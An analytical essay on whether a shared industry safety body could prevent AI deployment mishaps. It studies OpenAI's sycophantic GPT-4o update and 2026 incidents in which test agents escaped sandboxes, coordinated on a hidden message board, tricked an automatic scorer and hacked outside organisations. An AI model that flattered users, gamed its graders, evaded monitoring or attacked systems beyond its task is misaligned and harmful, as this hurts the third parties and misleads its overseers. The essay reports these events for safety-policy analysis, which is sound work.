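# Whether shared safety bodies could help AI developers prevent deployment mishaps

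## What a shared safety body could do about deployment mishaps

A shared safety body is an organisation through which competing firms pool safety staff, data, money or judgement. Airlines and nuclear operators have long worked through such bodies, and *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) credits them with a key part in making both industries safer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the frontier developers that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hope to launch a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Whether such a body would make AI mishaps rarer or milder depends on what goes wrong, and on whether people from another firm could have foreseen it.

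### What counts as a deployment mishap

A deployment mishap is unintended harm, or a loss of control, that happens when somebody puts an AI system to use. A faulty product update can cause one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the company gave ChatGPT users a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered them and validated their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. Mishaps can also involve agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news outlet Axios, reports that in 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company to try to do better on a cybersecurity test.

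The definition excludes intentional harm that a person does with AI, such as a scam with faked video. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent trying and failing to break out of its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment).

Deployment here includes use inside the company and tests on live networks. An agent with tools and a network connection can damage other people's computers even before its developer releases it, and the 2026 hack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A shared body that examined only finished products would act too late to prevent this kind of mishap.

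### How a developer decides to release a model

OpenAI has published enough about its procedure to outline the path from training to launch. The table follows that procedure, and its last column marks where outsiders can take part, or could if the developer let them.

| Step | What the developer does | Where outsiders can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Takes a base model, trains it on good answers, then rewards responses that score well for correctness, safety, user approval and so on | Seldom; an evaluator with standing access could |
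| Capability and behaviour tests | Runs sets of test questions; experienced staff also talk with the model and judge its manner | Through tests that several firms use |
| Safety tests | Checks whether the model helps malicious users and, for frontier models, whether it could cause severe harm; "red teams" attack it to find faults | External red teams, government institutes |
| Decision | An internal group reviews the results and advises; company leaders decide | No outside vote |
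| Staged release | Gives the model to a small number of users, studies their reactions, then widens access | Early users and invited testers |
| Monitoring | Watches usage and complaints | Users, researchers, other firms with similar faults |
| Rollback | Changes the model's standing instructions or restores an earlier version | Other firms, if they hear of the fault |

The company developing a model decides whether to deploy it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own staff, reads one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the leadership. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, has two thresholds, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*: a model with "High"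 capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes all three companies' policies as strong at controlling one organisation's release decisions but weak at coordinating with anyone else.

Such a procedure can stop a release. According to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, in September 2026 after internal tests showed it fell short of the company's standards. But OpenAI itself trained the model, chose the tests and decided whether to release it.

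Pre-release review of models by outsiders is still largely voluntary. Most large developers have given government institutes access to new models over the past two years, but Fladgate notes that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's models, but it would cover models already on the market, so its findings would mostly help fix problems after release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed the more intrusive step of embedding outside evaluators in a developer, with lasting, employee-like access. Only this arrangement would routinely cover training and internal testing. Some outside involvement now also has a legal side, as in the governance framework OpenAI (2026) published in May, which covers incident response and external expert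 input and sets out how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules.

### What competitors could pool

The most obvious job for a shared safety body is incident sharing, which means passing reports of failures and near misses between firms so that others can avoid them. Suppose one developer's agent escapes through a flaw in sandbox software that its rivals also use. If the developer tells them that week, they can fix the flaw before their own agents find it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says the main reason to share is that firms learn faster and do not repeat one another's mistakes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers borrow from the nuclear industry, points to reporting systems in nuclear power and aviation as models for reporting AI accidents and near misses. Sam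 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a culture of transparent reporting, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

A report cannot prevent the first mishap of its kind. It can help prevent another only if the firm that had the mishap is willing to share it and a firm running a similar system reads the report in time. To encourage firms to share, some industries use protected reporting, which promises that nobody will use a report to punish the reporter, or will do so only in limited ways.

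Firms can also use peer review, in which a team that includes experts from other firms inspects one firm's operations. Such a team might ask why a test machine can reach the internet at all, which the firm's own staff may no longer question. Felstead similarly argues that joint testing can expose blind spots peculiar to one laboratory. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt that the US government's own testing centre has the expertise and money to examine the most complex models. If they are right, many of the people fit to inspect a frontier developer work for its rivals. Peer review can prevent mishaps only if the inspected firm acts on the findings.

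Common tests and standards work earlier, by making a check that one firm learned the hard way routine for every firm. At present outsiders can hardly compare developers on safety. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), compares the published results of seven well-known models. Almost all the developers reported scores on the same capability tests. On tests of safety, fairness and related qualities, most entries were blank, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. Stanford HAI points out that the developers do test internally, but they seldom use a common scale. A shared minimum set of tests would prevent a firm from skipping a check that its rivals had learned to make. However, if every developer relies on the same test, a problem that the test misses could get past all of them.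 Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that strikes several firms at once because they share a supplier, method or assumption.

Fourth, a shared body could put pressure on firms that know about a danger and have not acted. Reports, reviewers and tests help firms that are unaware of the danger. The pressure can take the form of a poor grade that other chief executives see, a threat of expulsion, or money. Reddy, writing on a blog about AI liability, describes the financial version in American nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act makes every licensee liable for extra premiums after a major accident at any plant. Each operator therefore has a stake in how carefully the others work. If frontier developers carried a similar joint liability, a rival's poorly secured test environment could cost them money, and they would have a reason to insist on repairs before an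 agent escaped.

### Why firms might do too little alone, and a joint body no better

The economic case for pooling starts from the fact that a firm pays the full cost of its safeguards but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose one of five equal firms could adopt a safeguard that costs it $10 million and spares the industry $30 million in expected losses, because a serious mishap at any firm would damage public trust in all five and bring hasty regulation. The firm's share of the benefit is $6 million, so it declines, although the industry would have come out $20 million ahead. Mengesha similarly argues that firms predictably prepare too little for AI failures, because whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost while the benefit spreads over many others.

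Safety measures can take substantial computing and time. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. In the summer of 2026, it also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the newest models it planned to deploy while it tightened security. A competitor that did neither would have saved money and gained two weeks. Companies have allowed for this pressure in their own rules, so the least careful firm can lower the standard for the rest. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported, and Mengesha finds a similar allowance in Anthropic's proposals.

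Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In economists' experiments on climate cooperation, players pay into a common pot, and everybody suffers if the total falls short of a threshold. When players do not know the threshold, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Mengesha expects the same of AI developers, who disagree about how much risk is too much and do not know how the others would respond.

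Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagrees, and argues that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. He has a point about some mishaps. A chatbot that annoys or misleads its users drives them away, so its developer bears much of the loss. The argument is weaker for an agent that breaks into a stranger's network during a test, because the stranger was never a customer the developer could lose.

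A joint body does not remove these incentives, and they can cause it to fail. A firm may stay out, contribute nothing, and still benefit from the calmer regulators and better public mood that the members' work has produced. According to ETV Bharat, Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and favours making each company responsible for its own products. Meta's position is a stated principle, but it would leave a large developer free of any pressure from its peers.

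Secrecy is a subtler obstacle, since a useful incident report often reveals how a firm trains its models or what it is about to launch. Mengesha argues that managers also resist precise triggers that would limit their options, because vague commitments preserve bargaining power with regulators and rivals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has an information-sharing agreement among its members, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works. Members need some confidentiality to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they share their embarrassing failures or only the harmless ones.

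Members could also capture the body and run it for their own benefit. CNA reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, which gives him an interest in the charge, but the largest firms could indeed write tests that only they can afford to run, or judge one another leniently. Mengesha proposes an independent technical panel with rotating members as a partial remedy. Direct regulation could also favour large firms. RAND, an American research organisation, doubts that self-regulation will suffice under competitive pressure, but also warns that overly strict government security rules could create barriers for small firms.

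### What evidence could show an effect

The usual argument for a joint safety body, that accidents fell after an industry set one up, is weak evidence on its own. Equipment, laws and the skill of the workforce also change in the same years. Industries also tend to found such bodies just after a disaster, and an unusually bad period is usually followed by a more ordinary one whatever anybody does. The comparison is harder still for AI because developers replace their models every few months, so the accidents before and after would involve different systems.

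Comparing members with similar firms or sites outside the scheme helps show how much of an improvement is due to the scheme. If accidents fall from ten a year to six among members, and from ten to seven among non-members, about one of the four fewer accidents a year is attributable to the scheme. Even that estimate is open to doubt, because the firms that join may be the ones that were already improving. And if every frontier developer joins, there will be no comparison group.

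Randomised trials address the problem that organisations that choose to join may differ from those that don't. Researchers randomly assign hospitals, plants or teams to have the review or go without, and with enough of them, chance evens out the other differences. There are too few frontier developers for a trial that randomises companies to reveal much. A shared body could instead randomise which of several hundred minor model updates receive an outside reviewer, then count how many updates in each group developers had to roll back. It could learn about common faults this way, but catastrophes are too rare. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a developer that has made 30 releases without a serious mishap can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a mishap rate higher than about one in ten.

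Simpson and colleagues base their argument for industry consortia on regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. This evidence can show what a consortium did and whether safety improved during that time. To work out how much of the improvement the consortium caused, a researcher also needs some account of what would have happened without it.

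### Why incident counts do not measure risk

The best-known public counts of AI incidents are rising steeply. The AI Incident Database, an open repository of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in many languages, reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

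Neither figure measures how often deployment mishaps happen. Human editors vet the database's entries, which makes the records better but slower to appear, and coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. The totals for past years change as editors add old incidents. The counts also include crimes as well as accidents. Two of the three incidents that Stanford HAI highlights are frauds, one using faked videos of a Chinese actor and the other using cloned shop websites. In a survey in the same volume, the share of organisations that reported any AI incident stayed at 8% in 2024 and 2025, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

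Mills cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many of these episodes are not public, and most have caused no known harm. Some come from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour.

That total also lacks a denominator. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, as Mills notes, so a low rate of misbehaviour still yields many incidents. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an adversarial experiment where the task was impossible without escape. At that rate, the same model would produce 150 incidents in ten thousand such runs and 1,500 in a hundred thousand.

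The same problem would distort any evaluation of a shared safety body. If the body persuaded members to report near misses that they now keep to themselves, the number of reported incidents would rise in its first years even if mishaps were becoming rarer. To distinguish better reporting from worse safety, the body would have to record how many runs or users each count covers and grade every incident by the harm it did.

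## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering GPT-4o update is a useful first case because OpenAI and its staff have described most of the steps that led to it. Within about a week of the launch, OpenAI published a brief notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer post-mortem on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later added employees' recollections, drawing on interviews by The New York Times with more than 40 current and former staff.

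The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a wrong answer, call a weak business plan brilliant, or encourage someone to act on their anger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Many asked it for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI said had not been one of its main concerns.

### What changed in training

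OpenAI prepares a ChatGPT update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them in one model. The April update combined changes to how the model used customer feedback, how it remembered earlier conversations and how recent its data was. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

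Training rewards replies that score well on a combination of signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.66. If it counts for only half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

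OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also suspected that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some conversations, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

The update did well on offline evaluations, the sets of test questions that a model answers before release, but none of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned this work into a check that an update had to pass.

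OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of the first users with those of people still on the old version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. How often people returned had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

A model can do well on such a test because it flatters users. In experiments by Stanford researchers with about 2,400 people, those who received flattering advice about personal conflicts became less willing to apologise, yet they preferred the flattering models (The Decoder, *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*). The researchers concluded that the harmful feature also drives engagement (WTOP News, *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users*, 2026). But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found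 that 1,500 people making decisions about matters such as investments rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. That chatbot was much more sycophantic than products on the market, so people may like some flattery but tire of a lot of it. OpenAI conceded in its first notice that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

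After their usual hands-on trial, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", some of the company's expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.

Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more damaging account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told the company that HH felt off because it prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion was never included in the formal test results.

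OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because some of its specialists disliked it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said that this had been the wrong call. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and the A/B test over the people who had talked with the model.

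### From launch to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Some replies were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them.

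By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback removed HH but did not rid ChatGPT of sycophancy. The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was among the "last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

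It is hard to say how much harm the April update did in the few days it lasted. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. At least one of these people had begun those conversations in March, before HH existed, and the crises occurred under several versions of the model. A crisis during a conversation also does not prove that the chatbot caused it. The cases are still reason to take sycophancy seriously.

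### Missing knowledge and overruled knowledge

OpenAI lacked a way to measure sycophancy before a launch, and specialists from other firms could have supplied one. But some of its own specialists disliked the update, and its managers gave more weight to the user test, so more expertise would not necessarily have changed the decision.

How much each failing explains the launch depends on which account is right. If the testers had only a vague unease, a good test or an experienced outsider could have identified the problem. If the team was already discussing sycophancy on Slack, its members had identified the problem but lacked the authority to stop the release. The four arrangements below would have affected different parts of what happened.

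**A shared library of tests.** Tests for sycophancy existed well before April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Anthropic researchers also led two early published studies, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises. Perez and colleagues (2023) found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues (2024) examined whether five assistants matched users' views, changed factual answers when challenged or copied users' errors.

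OpenAI could therefore have used such tests without any joint body. A library would have helped mainly if its members had to run the tests before every launch. The evaluation would then have produced a sycophancy score alongside the good results.

That score might still have looked harmless. Early tests mostly checked whether a model agreed with false statements, whereas many of HH's worst replies endorsed feelings and plans, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Early tests also tended to ask one question at a time. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed each model for ten turns, and 94% of the failures identified came after the model's first reply.

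The library also would not have changed the reward signals unless OpenAI had run the library's tests during training. It would not have determined whether OpenAI launched the update, because OpenAI then used its tests of model misbehaviour mostly to track progress and seldom to block a release.

An outside panel that could only advise would have added opinions at the hands-on testing stage. A reviewer from Anthropic who had studied sycophancy might have recognised it in the model within an afternoon and said so. The managers could still have trusted the user test over that opinion, as they did when their own staff had doubts.

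OpenAI has since had a panel of this kind, though its members are researchers rather than competitors. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) announced a group of specialists to advise the company. OpenAI's earlier *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* had said that the company would remain accountable for its own choices. The council had strong reservations about "adult mode", a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, OpenAI said it would go ahead anyway, and the members unanimously objected in January 2026.

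In March the company delayed the feature, then put it on hold indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. By then employees and investors had also objected, and the company's age check was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. The council may have contributed to the outcome, but its advice alone had not changed the company's plans. The council also had months to object to a conspicuous new feature. OpenAI did not announce the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it might never have thought to show the update to a panel.

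**An outside panel able to delay release** could have overruled the managers' decision to launch. It would have cared less about ChatGPT's usage figures, and it could have asked for a sycophancy test or a longer trial in which invited users wrote comments as well as giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such a trial had a fair chance of exposing the flattery, since the wider public noticed it within three days.

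The panel would have needed to talk with the testers directly, because a summary of the offline evaluations and the A/B test would have given it no reason to object to the update. Reviews would also have slowed releases. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, so holding each one for a week would have added about five weeks of delay. Nobody has published how often testers dislike an update that turns out to be harmless.

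A delay would not have changed what the model learned in training. It also would not have helped the people already using GG, unless the panel had reviewed that version too.

An alert to other developers after the rollback could not have changed what happened between 24 and 29 April, but it might have affected the next developer that planned to train a model on thumbs-up data. However, OpenAI gave that warning in its public post-mortem within a week of the rollback. A confidential alert would have been more useful only if it included details missing from the post-mortem, such as the weights of the reward signals and the conversations that exposed the fault.

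More than a year later, sycophancy remains common across the industry. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight current models from seven developers, and each gave way to the simulated user in more than a quarter of the sycophancy scenarios. This suggests that knowing about the fault is not enough to remove it, though it does not show what rivals would have done had OpenAI kept quiet.

### What OpenAI changed and whether sycophancy fell

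In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These commitments address both the lack of sycophancy tests and the decision to overrule testers, but OpenAI still decides when a problem is serious enough to block a launch.

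OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, from September 2026, provides some evidence of stricter checks since then. It describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI introduced this evaluation as part of its protection against harmful cyber actions, so it does not show how the company would now treat a complaint about a chatbot's tone.

Sycophancy in OpenAI's models appears to have fallen, according to the company's own measurements. OpenAI claimed progress in the system card *GPT-5* when it released the model in August 2025. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early live use, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

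Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o. It also reports that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence, which are problems related to sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

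In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had one of the lowest failure rates, 27.4%, while the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a rate of 64.4%. They did not test GPT-4o, so their figures cannot show how much OpenAI's models have improved since then. They designed the scenarios to be difficult, so ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer failures.

The researchers also instructed Astra to put accuracy first, which cut its sycophancy failures to 3.1%. But it then failed to acknowledge users' feelings properly in 15.5% of the conversations written to test empathy, up from 0.9%. If every developer trained its models to pass a shared test of sycophancy alone, they could all end up with colder chatbots. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut Astra's sycophancy failures to 8.2% without this rise in empathy failures, although the researchers had tuned that prompt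 to their own scoring rules.

A model that users find cold is also a commercial problem. Some users complained that GPT-5 felt like losing a friend, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

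## The agent break-ins of 2026

The public noticed the flattering GPT-4o update within three days. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were running in their developers' tests, so no users could complain. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to find the first break-in by its agents.

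Both companies were running cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer asks a model to attack dummy systems to measure how dangerous it could be in the wrong hands. The developer turns off the safeguards that would block such requests from customers, because leaving them on would hide what the model can do. The test is safe only while the model cannot reach anyone else's computers.

### Dates and harm

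Most of the dates below come from the developers' own accounts, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Australian dates come from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) presents these messages in chronological order. The information about Meta, and most of the information about the harm to Hugging Face, comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

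| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told others | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | The organisations on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one on 30 July; the public on 30 July | At one, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Its malicious software ran on 15 systems, including a security company's. At a third, it compromised an application |
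| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | The agency on 10 September; the public in late September | The agent retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it saw personal information |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face and the public by 21 July | Agents ran code on 41 servers and took full control of at least one. They accessed credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories |
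| Meta: real-world systems | During testing before a release | By August | The public by 26 August | Its models hacked outside systems |

The table simplifies the two OpenAI cases. In June, OpenAI's agent also reached three other Australian systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). In the July incident, agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used four accounts on other outside services. They also attacked OpenAI itself and were able to read 956 secrets stored there, according to Axios.

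Hugging Face detected its intruder and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agent it was. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

The list of break-ins is probably incomplete. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic found the break-ins only by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Agents had broken into real systems in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. A developer that checked a few hundred runs at random would very likely have found nothing.

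### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face attack. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in software that they all used to install packages. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, but they began using the software to post messages to each other. On 26 May, an agent used the same software to reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May.

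A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff who responded traced the activity to agents using the message board. According to Axios, the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. By 4 July, the agents had put so much load on the software that it failed. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the software and resumed testing. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

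OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, the managers knew of the testers' doubts. In July, one part of the company was repairing software damaged by behaviour that another part had seen six weeks earlier. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

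### What outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited two independent groups, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, to study what its agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so.

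They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, the agents most often joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI later found that the attack could not have raised the agents' scores, because its own version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

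The investigation could explain the agents' behaviour much better than OpenAI's. The company limited it to 7–13 July, which excluded the alert of 27 June and the incident of 5 July. Greenblatt lists other questions that were out of scope, including whether the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be effective. A peer review team would want to ask these questions. Outside inspectors would also need permission to ask why the staff let the test continue if they are to help other developers avoid the same decision.

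The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for fuller investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner. A shared body would need both kinds of inquiry, since developers may start many new test runs while a full investigation is under way.

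### Whether the incidents had a common cause

The immediate cause of Anthropic's three break-ins was a live internet connection in the test environment, which a contractor called Irregular had supplied. The connection resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation, so when they came across real systems, they mostly took them for part of the exercise.

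OpenAI's test machines, by contrast, had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI (2026) says that its agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. The agents were also unusually persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded some agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

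The Medicare break-in happened while an internal agent was researching medical spending, not during a cybersecurity test. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal.

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, and the company's own evidence partly counts against it. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Three models in three different situations are not enough to show whether newer models are reliably better at this, as Anthropic admits.

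No single repair would therefore have prevented all three incidents. Disconnecting Irregular's machines would have prevented Anthropic's but not OpenAI's. In all three cases, however, the developers relaxed the safeguards on capable agents and did not watch them closely enough to stop the attacks in progress. A common rule on live monitoring would have applied to all three, whatever route the agent took.

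### Irregular as a shared supplier

Irregular's faulty environment is a small example of common-cause failure. A single misconfiguration exposed three unrelated organisations to three different models, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed it for months. Each company could have checked the connection, and Anthropic says both could have read the logs more thoroughly.

The fault could have been more serious if other developers were using the same environment. At least one other developer had trouble involving the contractor. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI acknowledged other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, and said they were separate from the Hugging Face attack. This doesn't establish that the same misconfiguration was to blame, since an evaluator that works for several developers can have more than one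 kind of accident.

Developers still have good reasons to share a contractor. Anthropic says outside partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone and an independent assessment of its models. If each developer built its own tests to avoid a common fault, it would lose that independent assessment and might make the same mistake with no outsider to find it.

A shared supplier can also spread a warning easily. If Irregular had found the open connection in April, it could have closed it for every client and told them all to search their past runs, without revealing which client's model had done what. Even developers reluctant to describe an embarrassing accident to a rival could have learned what they needed to know.

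Irregular could not send such a warning because it did not know about the break-ins until 27 July, when Anthropic, which had found them in its own transcripts, told it. Even a contractor that does know has a commercial reason to keep quiet, since a warning would reveal its mistake to its customers. Developers could use their contracts to require any evaluator to tell all its clients within, say, two days of finding a fault in a test environment. A joint body could write the clause once and ask every member to use it.

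Software suppliers already work somewhat like this. By 8 July, OpenAI had told JFrog, which makes the package software, about one of the flaws its agents had used, so JFrog could repair the product for all its customers. But OpenAI's report was about a flaw in the software, and other AI developers also needed to know that agents were looking for such flaws and telling one another about them.

### What an earlier warning could have prevented

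A warning was possible as early as April. If Anthropic or Irregular had found the first break-in by the end of that month and told other developers at once, OpenAI would have had seven weeks before its agent entered the Medicare portal and ten weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic could also have prevented any of its own later break-ins.

It is less clear that OpenAI would have responded correctly to the warning. If the message had been "check that your test machines are offline", OpenAI could have checked, found no direct connection and carried on. To prevent the Hugging Face attack, it would have had to respond by monitoring all traffic leaving its test machines and stopping a run at the first unexplained connection. It would then have stopped the run at the unauthorised connection of 26 May. The Medicare agent presumably needed the web for its research, so OpenAI would instead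 have had to limit what an agent may do when a website refuses it data.

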